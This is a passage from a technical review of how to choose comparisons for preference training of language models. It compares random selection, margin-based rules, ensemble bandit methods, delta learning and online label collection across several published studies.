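Researchers have tested random selection more thoroughly on supervised fine-tuning data than on preference data. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared it with four popular selection methods in more than 60 set-ups, and none of the four beat it consistently. One method, Cherry, looked best when choosing 5,000 examples from the Dolly dataset but was the worst at 10,000. Selection could also cost more than it saved. Running Cherry on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset cost about $111, while training on the whole dataset cost about $16.

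*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) found that, on two datasets of around a million examples, nearly every method in which a model scores its own data struggled to beat random selection significantly. Its comparisons suggest that diversity matters more than quality, which favours random selection because a random sample roughly preserves the pool's variety. But *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) found an exception called RDS+, which kept improving as the pool grew and beat all the other methods by at least two points on average.

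These studies choose from examples that already have answers, so they are only indirect evidence about choosing what to label. Studies of active learning in image classification are closer to that problem. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, found that active learning improved on random selection by 1–4%, while pretraining and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) improved on it by up to 60%. When combined with the best mix of these techniques, methods based on uncertainty still added a small, statistically significant gain, but some methods based on diversity did no better than random selection. Earlier, *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (2020) had found no gain from active learning once the networks were well regularised (trained in ways that limit overfitting).

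Some published gains may simply reflect weak baselines. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) found that the reported performance of random selection varies by as much as 13% between studies that use the same dataset and settings, which is several times the gain Werner and colleagues found for active learning. The review recommends repeated random runs as a minimum. A slightly better baseline can also change the outcome. In three-dimensional medical images, which are mostly background, *nnActive* (2025) found that active methods beat plain random selection but often did worse than random selection that deliberately included more of the foreground.

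A developer also can't tell which rule will suit a new task without labelling enough data to compare the rules, and by then most of the potential saving is gone. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), a survey of practitioners, warns that a set-up chosen in advance may do worse than choosing at random.

None of this shows that pretraining makes random selection strong, and one study found the reverse. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) report that selecting examples by uncertainty let pretrained models use up to five times fewer labels, while models without pretraining gained nothing or did worse. Suppose a classifier has been trained only on red squares and blue circles. Those examples don't determine whether it should sort by colour or by shape, but a label on a blue square would. Tamkin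 and colleagues found that pretrained models represent such attributes more distinctly, which may be why their uncertainty identifies the informative examples. Those examples were often unusual, such as rare product categories or objects against atypical backgrounds. A random draw will include few of them, but getting them wrong may barely change a policy's average win rate over ordinary prompts, which is the measure Oh and colleagues used.

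## Do close or clear comparisons teach a model more?

Muldrew and colleagues favour labelling the comparisons with the largest predicted margins, while Yang and colleagues favour those with the smallest. Yet both groups trained with DPO and measured margins with the policy's implicit rewards. The weight in the DPO gradient shows when each approach should work better.

### The expected weight of a label

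The following calculation is original here and does not come from any of the papers. Suppose the policy predicts a margin of m, and on comparisons with that margin it agrees with the oracle with probability a. DPO gives the update a weight of σ(−m) when the policy was right and σ(m) when it was wrong. The expected weight is therefore

a σ(−m) + (1 − a) σ(m)

This is 0.5 at a margin of zero, for any value of a. At larger margins, it depends on how often the policy is right.

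| Policy's accuracy at this margin | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 | Very large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As high as the margin implies | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 63% | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Large-margin pairs have a higher expected weight than ties only where the policy is wrong more than half the time. The second row is close to the 63.1% accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured on the largest-margin pairs within each prompt. At that accuracy, the expected weight is at least 0.37, which is at most about a quarter less than the weight of a tie. That difference is too small to explain why adding these pairs lowered the win rate.

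Muldrew and colleagues found many confident mistakes among the comparisons they selected, but they don't say whether these were the majority. Their main experiments restarted from the original model in every round, so each new label began training with a weight of 0.5, however large the margin had been when the rule picked the comparison. The large weight on confident mistakes could act directly only in a version that used less compute, which continued training from the current policy. In the main experiments, the benefit more likely came from labels that contradicted what the policy had inferred from earlier ones.

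The gradient also depends on what the weight multiplies, which is the difference between the two responses' gradients. This difference is small for similar responses. To match the update from a tie, a comparison with a margin of 3 would need a difference 5.5 times as large if the policy is calibrated, but only 1.3 times as large at 63% accuracy. Clear comparisons may often reach 1.3 times, since their responses tend to differ more.

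But a larger gradient can also come from differences unrelated to quality. *DCRM* (2025) describes the ideal pair as one with a large difference in reward and a small distance between the responses. Its measure of pair quality combines the two, and datasets that score higher tend to produce better policies.

### Updates that cancel out

The expected weight measures the size of an update but ignores its direction. If two responses are equally good, half the labels push the policy one way and half push it back. Let p be the probability that the oracle prefers the first response, and m the policy's margin in favour of that response. Averaged over the possible labels, the update is the gradient difference multiplied by

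p − σ(m)

This is the difference between the oracle's actual preference rate and the rate the policy predicts. Four cases show how it differs from the expected weight.

| Policy's margin for the first response | Chance that the oracle prefers it | Expected weight | Average push, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 95% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

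When the policy scores two responses almost equally, it learns a great deal from the label if the oracle clearly prefers one, and nothing on average if the oracle has no clear preference. When the policy confidently favors one response, it learns the most if it is wrong and almost nothing if it is right. The policy's margin doesn't show whether the oracle has a clear preference or agrees with the policy, so any rule based only on that margin relies on the pool containing enough useful comparisons.

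### The conditions behind the opposite findings

The two groups worked under very different conditions.

| | Muldrew and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Better than random | Largest margins | Smallest margins |
| Earlier preference training | None | DPO on 10,000 examples |
| Size of policy | About 0.8 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Task | Film reviews or Reddit summaries | General instructions |
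| Labels | 128 to 768 | Up to 20,000 in one round |
| Start of each new round | Original weights | Current policy |

In the first column, the policy that ranked the second batch had been trained on only 128 of the oracle's labels, with 50 or 70 passes over them. It could easily have become confident about accidental features of so small a sample. A policy trained on 10,000 examples should make fewer such mistakes, so more of its large margins will belong to comparisons it already ranks correctly. This fits Yang and colleagues' explanation of the conflict.

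Other explanations are possible, because the tasks, models and oracles also changed. Muldrew and colleagues found that selecting comparisons with large margins beat random selection after a few hundred labels, but they didn't test the smallest-margin rule, so close comparisons might have done even better.

### Clear to the oracle but close for the policy

If a second model can estimate how clear a comparison is to the oracle, a selection rule no longer has to rely on the policy's margin alone. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine the two margins in one score:

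score = |margin from an external reward model| − |policy's implicit margin|

The score is highest when the external model rates one response much higher than the other and the policy rates them almost equally, as in the second of the four cases above.

To test the score, Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 40% of pairs from existing preference datasets, about 24,000 pairs, and trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on them. They mainly used SimPO, a relative of DPO that takes the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward and needs no reference policy. Compared with training on a random 40%, training on these pairs raised length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Selecting pairs only for a large external margin, or only for a small implicit margin, gave smaller improvements.

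These experiments filtered pairs that the external reward model had already labelled. To use the score to choose which pairs people label, a developer would need a cheaper model to predict their judgments. The policy's margin also has a different meaning here because Huang and colleagues used SimPO's implicit reward to avoid DPO's cold-start problem. A small margin means only that the policy is about equally likely, per token, to write either response.

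Without absolute values, the score would be highest for pairs where the policy confidently disagrees with the label. Muldrew and colleagues hoped to find such pairs, but some of the policy's apparent mistakes are really the oracle's, and labelling more of them makes the policy worse. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reward model put a wrong answer 6.2 points ahead of a right one, while the policy put the right answer 5.5 points ahead. This pair scores 11.7 without absolute values, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and 0.7 with them, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 also agreed with the labels more often on pairs chosen using absolute values.

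Huang and colleagues also prove that selection can speed up training in a simplified model with a separate parameter for every response. Always training on the comparison with the largest difference between the true and implicit margins takes less than half as many steps as sampling uniformly. The theorem assumes that the true margins are known, but developers buy labels to learn them.

*Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between implicit and external margins. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had external margins of every size, including strongly negative ones. So a study that favours small margins and a study that favours large ones may be recommending the same comparison, if the first measures margins with the policy and the second with a reward model. External models can also disagree. Pairs chosen for their wide margin under one strong reward model could be ambiguous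 under another that did about equally well on a standard benchmark.

### The delta learning hypothesis

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) offers another argument for clear comparisons, one that doesn't involve the policy's predictions. It proposes that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when neither is better than what it already writes. Imitating the better response would not help the policy and might harm it, but preference training on the pair can teach the policy to write better responses than either one.

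Geng and colleagues showed that DPO can extrapolate strongly from a consistent difference, even far beyond what anyone would want. They used a deliberately trivial measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B initially averaged 5.9 headings. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, while pairs with three headings on each side left it close to the original, at 6.1.

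The gains were smaller when quality was harder to define. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. Its average score over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training on the reversed preferences instead lowered the average to 63.2, and supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses lowered it to 62.7.

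A result for logistic regression shows why this can work. The ideal classifier, the student and two teachers are each represented as a direction in a high-dimensional space. A classifier is more accurate the more closely its direction lines up with the ideal one. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions, towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. Because the better teacher lines up more closely with the ideal, this difference always has a component in the ideal direction, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. In a high-dimensional space, these are nearly at right angles to the student's errors, so they seldom reinforce them. The student improves for a while, but with too much training it starts to learn the teachers' errors.

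The large experiment used Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, after supervised fine-tuning but before any preference training. Geng and colleagues paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter version and always marked the larger model's response as better. Training on these pairs raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which has responses from much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels, raised it to 63.0.

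To find out how large a gap is needed, Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o rated samples of the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average rating gap between paired responses until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Training on two of the pairings made the policy worse. In these, the 72-billion-parameter model's responses were preferred to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. Both responses in each pair were much better than the policy's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both, so Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was learning to avoid good behaviour.

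### Nine ways to choose a pair

Melikidze and colleagues applied the hypothesis to active selection in *ActiveUltraFeedback* and compared the result with established rules in a single system. Thirty language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 60,000 prompts. A large Qwen 3 model acted as judge, and the system retrained its ensemble of 20 reward networks after every 64 comparisons. It then trained a policy and a separate reward model on the finished dataset, starting both from the Tülu 3 8B model that Geng and colleagues used.

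The ensemble gives each response a range of plausible rewards, extending one or two standard deviations either side of its average prediction. One response's chance of beating another is highest if its reward is at the top of its range and the other's is at the bottom, and lowest in the reverse case. InfoMax picks the pair for which this chance is most uncertain, and DeltaUCB picks the pair for which it could be highest. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward for each response from its range and picks the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and picks the response with the lowest draw.

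Suppose the ranges for four responses are 2.8 to 3.2 for P, 2.6 to 3.0 for Q, −1.0 to 2.0 for R and −1.2 to −0.8 for S. InfoMax compares R with S, where the chance that R wins could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.96. DeltaUCB compares P with S, and DRTS nearly always compares P or Q with S. Double Thompson sampling is designed to find the best response, so it compares P with Q. MaxMinLCB, another rule from bandit theory, also compares P with Q. It picks the response whose worst-case chance of beating any rival is highest, then the rival that comes closest to beating that response.

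The other four methods don't use the ensemble. Random selection draws any two responses. MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 and pairs the best with the worst. The UltraFeedback method has the judge rate four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three. DeltaQwen always labels the response of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as preferred to that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one, without using the judge.

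The table gives the average rating of the preferred responses, their average lead over the rejected ones, and the improvement in each trained model. Policy scores are averages over four benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the starting model scored 0.506. Reward-model scores come from RewardBench 2, where the starting model scored 0.290.

| Method | Responses judged per prompt | Rating of preferred response | Gap in rating | Gain for policy | Gain for reward model |
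|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.52 | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 4.75 | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.93 | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 4.55 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.67 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson | 2 | 4.86 | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.86 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
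| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

All four methods with gaps above 1.5 improved the policy at least twice as much as random selection did. The three rules from the bandit literature, which have the smallest gaps, did worse than random selection. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses but compared them with others that were nearly as good. Many of InfoMax's comparisons were between two mediocre responses, because large recent models almost always score highly, which left the ensemble least certain about small, erratic models.

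Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones. The reward model improved more gradually, and took about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the original UltraFeedback data. On three other sets of 80,000, 140,000 and 272,000 prompts, policies trained on comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB also improved more than those trained on random ones, gaining 0.088 to 0.114 compared with 0.033 to 0.052.

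Some of these figures look too high. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gain for the policy was 0.114 with DRTS and 0.101 with DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random selection. But the average gains for the reward model were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from random selection. They had also tuned the ensemble separately for each active rule, picking the best of up to twelve settings by benchmark score, which tends to inflate the score when runs are noisy. Random selection had no such settings to tune.

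A large part of the policy's gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, on which DRTS gained 0.259 and random selection 0.077. DRTS also had a higher average gain on the other three benchmarks, which test mathematics, instruction following and truthfulness. It gained 0.083, compared with 0.077 for DeltaQwen and 0.036 for random selection.

The training method makes more difference. With SimPO, random selection gained 0.166, close to DRTS at 0.181 and DeltaUCB at 0.175. The standard deviation across repeated SimPO runs was 0.015. With IPO, random selection gained 0.123, DRTS 0.158 and DeltaUCB 0.126. Random selection needed large datasets to do this well, so choosing wide gaps still saved labels. But with enough labels, much of the advantage of clear comparisons disappeared under methods other than DPO.

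### Unequal models and wide gaps

A rule that favours wide rating gaps can select them only if the pool contains them. Random pairs in *ActiveUltraFeedback* differed by 0.96 points on average. If the ratings followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be 0.85, and the best and worst of 30 responses would differ by about 3.5 points. The actual gap with the MaxMin method was 3.3 points.

Now suppose a single policy writes all the responses, and their quality varies a third as much. The best and worst of eight would then differ by only 0.8 points, less than the gap between two random responses from the 30 models. Doubling the number of samples to sixteen would increase the difference to 1.0. Using models of more unequal quality therefore widens gaps much more effectively than taking more samples from one model.

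Melikidze and colleagues tested this by changing the pool and running DRTS again.

| Pool | Gain for policy |
|---|---|
| All 30 models | 0.112 |
| 15 largest | 0.017 |
| 15 smallest | 0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 0.090 |

With only the largest models in the pool, most of the benefit disappeared, and the policy improved less than it had with random pairs from the full pool. Strong models don't always differ enough for the rule to work. The pool of ten did better than either pool of fifteen because it included both extremes.

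This helps reconcile the result with Oh and colleagues' finding that choosing the pairs with the largest margins did worse than random selection. Their policies wrote all the responses, and the margins were the policy's own implicit ones. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, an ensemble trained on the judge's labels predicted the gaps, and the policy hadn't started preference training. Every pair therefore started DPO with a weight of 0.5, so the benefit of wide gaps there can't come from correcting the policy's confident mistakes.

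Melikidze and colleagues stress that their method saves labels rather than computation, because it needs a pool of 30 responses for every prompt it considers. Generating them for the UltraFeedback prompts took about 600 GPU-hours, compared with 32 for the active-learning loop. The researchers suggest choosing which models to query before generating any responses, and the result for the pool of ten shows that a smaller pool can keep most of the gain.

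### Wider gaps or better winners

Clear comparisons often have very good winners, so the winner's quality could explain the gain. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that it mostly explains the gain. They also trained Tülu 3 8B from its supervised checkpoint, using five responses per prompt that a reward model had ranked.

Training with the best response as preferred and the worst as rejected gave a length-corrected win rate of 36.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing the worst response with the second best lowered the win rate only to 33.6%, while replacing the best with the second worst lowered it to 25.8%. In a further test, Pan and colleagues kept the preferred responses identical and widened the gap between preferred and rejected responses, which added 0.8 points in one case and 1.4 in another. Using better preferred responses at a similar gap added 7.1 and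 8.7 points.

They support this with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If preferred responses come independently from a distribution π⁺ and rejected ones from π⁻, that policy is proportional to

( π⁺(y|x) / π⁻(y|x) )^(1/β) × π₀(y|x)

If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy π₀, the formula reduces to π⁺, so the trained policy reproduces the preferred responses and can't improve on them. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the preferred responses limit performance. But β is usually closer to 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. A response twice as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones then becomes about a thousand times as likely relative to the reference policy. The policy can therefore move far beyond its examples, as it did with the bold headings.

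The results of *ActiveUltraFeedback* also suggest that the gap matters apart from the quality of the preferred response. DRTS and the UltraFeedback method chose preferred responses with the same average rating, 4.75. DRTS had a gap of 2.78 points and improved the policy by 0.127, while the UltraFeedback method had a gap of 0.94 and improved it by 0.036. The UltraFeedback method also chose better preferred responses than random selection, with almost the same gap, but did no better. These aren't controlled comparisons, since the methods also choose responses from different models, and ratings close to the maximum of 5 may hide real differences in quality.

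The two accounts agree that widening the gap between responses eventually stops helping. Geng and colleagues found a plateau, and the gaps that Pan and colleagues widened may already have been on it. The accounts disagree about how much it helps to improve the preferred response. Geng and colleagues found that improvements add little once the response reaches the policy's own level, while Pan and colleagues found large gains throughout. The choice of benchmarks may explain part of this difference, because Pan and colleagues' largest gains were on AlpacaEval 2, whereas Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks.

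### Clear comparisons that need no label

A comparison can be very useful for training even if its label is hardly worth buying. When a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model answer the same prompt, a developer can guess that the larger model's answer is better and usually be right. DeltaQwen relies on this guess instead of labels, and it gave the largest policy gain under DPO of the nine methods.

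To test the value of the labels directly, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset. GPT-4o's labels matched the guesses based on model size 80.5% of the time. Training on them brought no overall benefit, with an average score of 62.9 compared with 63.4 for the guesses. This fits Ji and colleagues' earlier finding that a policy could label its own high-margin comparisons with little loss.

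DRTS and DeltaUCB choose pairs in which the ensemble already predicts a clear winner, then send them to the judge. Melikidze and colleagues don't report results for training on the predicted winner without the judge's label, so a developer with a limited label budget can't tell how much of the gain depends on labeling these pairs. The ensemble does need some labels to learn which responses are good.

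Guessing from model size also has limits. DeltaQwen's reward model gained only 0.100, far less than with random selection, and its policy also did worse than random selection's under both IPO and SimPO. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in a dataset that always compares the same two models. The method also needs two models that the developer already knows how to rank, and such a pair may not exist for a specialist subject or a language with little training data.

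## How much of the gain comes from selection and how much from fresh responses?

Unlike ordinary DPO on a finished dataset, most active systems choose which comparisons to label and keep generating new responses from a policy that improves as the labels come in. When such a system beats a fixed dataset, either change could be the reason. Separating the two requires a control that also gets fresh responses but picks its comparisons at random. Oh and colleagues ran that control and found no consistent gain from their acquisition rule. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the Google DeepMind study with a similar control and many more labels, Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided selection each bring enormous gains.

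### Four ways to collect the labels

Asghari and colleagues started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning but before any preference training. They split 202,000 prompts from an internal collection, which covers writing, coding, mathematics and many other topics, into 200,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final evaluation. The simulated annotator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, provided one label per training prompt, in batches of 64.

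The four arms differ as follows.

| Arm | Who writes the labelled responses | Pair sent to the oracle | Pairs that train the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Initial policy | Two ordinary samples | Two ordinary samples |
| Periodic | Policy retrained every 400 batches | Two ordinary samples | Two ordinary samples |
| Online | Current policy, updated every batch | Random two of sixteen | The labelled pair, plus high- and low-scoring responses |
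| Information-directed | Current policy, updated every batch | Most disputed two of sixteen | The labelled pair, plus high- and low-scoring responses |

The information-directed arm uses an epistemic neural network with 100 reward heads and picks the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across the heads. The extra heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

For the evaluation, the trained policy and the initial model both answer the 1,000 held-out prompts. The win rate is the simulator's probability of choosing the trained policy's answer, averaged over the prompts.

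With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed arm reached a win rate that the offline arm needed more than 200,000 labels to match. This main result compares the two arms that differ most. Comparing the information-directed arm with the plain online arm isolates the effect of selection, but Asghari and colleagues plot both curves without quantifying the gap. They write that all three alternatives do much better than offline training, and they single out the information-directed arm for its large improvement. A newsletter commentary on the study, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, describes the plain online and periodic arms as helping without closing the gap. So selection accounts for some of the tenfold reduction in labels, but not all of it.

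The comparison between the online arms is fairly free of confounds. The information-directed arm also has a larger network for its main reward estimate, but Asghari and colleagues found that it did not help the other arms.

The rest of the gain can't all be credited to fresh responses. The offline policy also trains on responses it has just written, because a reward model can score any text without new labels from the oracle. But the offline reward model is trained only on labels for the initial policy's responses, so it becomes outdated as later responses start to look different. The online arm fixes this, but it also trains on high- and low-scoring responses instead of ordinary samples, and it uses a modified update rule. Asghari and colleagues gave the offline arm neither advantage, so some of the apparent benefit of freshness may come from training on responses with wider gaps in score.

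### Periodic and online updating

The periodic arm always retrains from the initial parameters, using all the labels collected so far. Its first 400 batches, which contain 25,600 labels, use the initial policy's responses, so it is still the same as the offline arm at the 20,000-label mark.

Shorter periods work better, but each one requires retraining both models from scratch. Over 200,000 labels, or 3,125 batches, retraining every 400 batches makes the reward model process about 4.6 times as many batches as a single pass would. Retraining after every batch would raise that to about 1,560 times. Online updating keeps responses just as fresh with less compute by adjusting the existing models a little after each batch. The later discussion of the schedule covers how long rounds should be when people supply the labels.

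### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels chosen by their method would match a billion offline ones. Nobody has collected a billion labels to check. They fitted a curve to the win rates of each arm,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the curve passes 50%, and b sets how quickly the remaining distance to 100% shrinks. They then extended both curves. For the offline arm that means going 5,000 times beyond the 200,000 prompts in the experiment.

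Under this formula, the saving grows as a power of the number of labels. If the saving is exactly tenfold at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed arm as for the offline arm. A ratio of 1.8 would cut the projected saving at a million labels from 1,000 to about 230. The formula also assumes that every method would reach a 100% win rate with enough labels. If the information-directed arm levelled off at 90%, the saving would stop growing and might shrink. The tenfold saving was measured in one simulator, but the thousandfold projection depends on the shape of the curve far outside the data.

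### The affirmative nudge

Asghari and colleagues found that the win rate of earlier online algorithms rises at first and then falls sharply after some number of batches. Keeping a checkpoint from before the fall, or lowering the learning rate to delay it, gave worse results than Asghari and colleagues' fix, which adds one small constant to the update rule.

For a response y compared with y′, the policy update is

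( p(y beats y′) − ½ + ε ) × ∇log π(y|x)

minus a penalty for moving away from a running average of the policy's recent parameters. Here p comes from the reward model and ε is the constant, which they call the affirmative nudge. The system applies the rule to each pair in both orders. Suppose the reward model gives y an 80% chance of winning. Without the nudge, the policy raises the probability of y with a strength of 0.3 and lowers that of y′ with the same strength. With an ε of 0.05, the strengths become 0.35 and 0.25, so the pair as a whole gets a push upwards.

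Asghari and colleagues show that this prevents the collapse without a lower learning rate, but they don't explain why. Adding a constant to every reward should make no difference on average when a policy trains on random samples of its own text, because the effects cancel out. In their experiments, though, the policy chooses each token of a candidate response from only the five most probable. Adding the constant therefore moves probability towards those tokens and away from the thousands of unlikely ones, which may be enough to stop the policy from drifting into nonsense. This explanation is a guess, and they report no test of it.

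An online arm that collapses will look worse than it should, so if earlier studies ran online baselines without a fix like the nudge, they may have underestimated the gain from fresh responses alone.

### The labelled pairs and the training pairs

In DPO, the comparison that the oracle labels is also the comparison that trains the policy. Asghari and colleagues separate the two. In each step of the online arms:

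1. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The oracle labels one pair per prompt, and the reward model trains on those 64 labels.
3. The updated reward model scores all sixteen responses.
4. The policy trains on the labelled pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to the same prompt.
5. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 new prompts and trains, without any labels, on the highest against the lowest and the second-highest against the second-lowest.

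That makes 256 training pairs per step, and the oracle has labelled about a quarter of them. Even for those, the policy uses the probability that the reward model predicts after learning from the label, not the label itself.

The labelled pairs in the information-directed arm probably contribute even less to the policy than their number suggests, because labels are most useful on pairs the reward model can't yet predict, and pairs with wide predicted gaps update the policy most. In comparison B from the earlier example, the heads disagree and the predicted margin is 0.4. The reward model gives the first response a 60% chance of winning, so the strength of the update (ignoring the nudge) is 0.1. For comparison C, with its margin of 3.0, the strength is 0.45.

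This arrangement depends on a reward model. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from labels. The best version they found did somewhat better than the offline arm but fell well short of the online arm.

An uncertain comparison can be the best one to label but a poor one to train a policy on, which may explain much of the disagreement over whether to choose uncertain comparisons or ones with wide gaps. The results of Melikidze and colleagues, who trained the policy on the same pairs they selected for labeling, fit this. Data selected by InfoMax trained a worse DPO policy than randomly selected data did, but a slightly better reward model. The reward model's lead was 0.019, just below the 0.02 that they treat as significant.

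The reconciliation is only partial. Asghari and colleagues ran no arm that sent the widest predicted gaps to the oracle, so they can't show that uncertain pairs are better to label. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, labels on wide gaps trained reward models about as well as labels on uncertain pairs, which suggests that one pair can sometimes serve both purposes. Asghari and colleagues also ran no arm that trained the policy only on the labelled pairs, which would have shown how much the separation helps. The disagreement between Muldrew and colleagues, who favour large margins, and Yang and colleagues, who favour small ones, remains unresolved because both used DPO, where the pairs labelled and the pairs used for training can't be separated.

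### The same split on smaller models

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison earlier with public models, in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model providing the preference labels. They compared offline training, online training on two ordinary samples, and their own active method, SEA, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC. Online training beat offline training for every combination of model size and loss, and SEA beat both. SEA needed between a fifth and a half of the labels that ordinary online training used to reach the same win rate.

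Besides selecting comparisons, SEA uses its ensemble of reward networks to label extra pairs for the policy to train on. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the method's parts separately, using DPO on the smallest model, and found that selection and fresh responses both contributed. Active selection alone improved on ordinary online training, and adding the ensemble's labels improved results further. They also tried a version that trained the ensemble but left the policy unchanged, picking the best of several responses at the end, much as Dwaracherla and colleagues had done. This version stopped improving once the ensemble had converged, because the fixed policy could not generate better responses.

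How much selection contributed depended heavily on the rule. The largest-margin rule of Muldrew and colleagues saved many labels on the 1-billion-parameter model but did no better than ordinary online training at 6.9 billion. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as oracle, training with the same rule improved the model quickly at first but then fell behind ordinary online training. SEA kept its lead in both cases. This supports the earlier caution that Oh and colleagues' null result may not extend to rules based on an ensemble.

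Liu, Chen and colleagues then held everything else fixed and compared three ways of using the ensemble. The first picks the pair with the most uncertain margin. The second, double Thompson sampling, looks for the two best responses. The third, which SEA uses when labels come from paid annotators, draws one network at random, takes the response that network scores highest, and pairs it with the response that makes the outcome hardest to predict.

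In the four-response example from the section on close and clear comparisons, double Thompson sampling compared the two good responses, P and Q, while InfoMax compared R with S. SEA's rule, the third, would start with P or Q and pair it with R, whose quality is uncertain. The chance that P beats R could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.99, a wider range than the 0.45 to 0.65 for P against Q. This comparison tests whether R is good, and it will often produce a fairly wide gap between the two responses.

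SEA's rule produced the best policy, followed by the pure uncertainty rule and then double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues had found double Thompson sampling far ahead of infomax. Fresh responses are a likely reason for the reversal. The language model never changed in the older experiment, so infomax could keep selecting poor responses until the labels ran out. A policy in training stops generating most of those responses, so the remaining uncertainty is more often about responses that matter. The older experiment also tested a reward model's choices rather than a trained policy.

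Double Thompson sampling does have one advantage when the labels come from people using a live product. These users have to read both responses, and this rule gave them the best ones, while the pure uncertainty rule gave them the worst.

### Bonuses that change what the policy writes

An acquisition rule can pick only from responses that the policy has generated. If a good response is so unlikely that it doesn't appear in sixteen or even a hundred samples, no rule can select it. Exploration bonuses address this by changing the training objective so that the policy generates responses that are less familiar.

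Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that ordinary online DPO can need very many labels without such a bonus. In their example, there is one prompt with two possible responses, and the reference policy hardly ever writes the better one. If β, the strength of the divergence penalty, is below about 0.087, there is a fair chance that every policy online DPO produces during the first ½e^(1/(8β)) labels scores at least 1/8 below the best achievable score. That is only six labels at a β of 0.05, but about 134,000 at 0.01. The theorem doesn't cover the β of 0.1 that Yang and colleagues used. It also doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' guarantee for simple sampling, which is almost useless when β is tiny.

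The method in the paper, XPO, changes one line of online DPO. In each round it compares a response from the current policy with a response ỹ from the reference policy, and it trains the policy to minimise

DPO loss + α Σ log π(ỹ|x)

The added term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy wrote, and α sets how strongly. Rearranging the formula behind DPO shows why this counts as exploration:

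β log Z(x) = r(x, ỹ) − β log( π(ỹ|x) / π₀(ỹ|x) )

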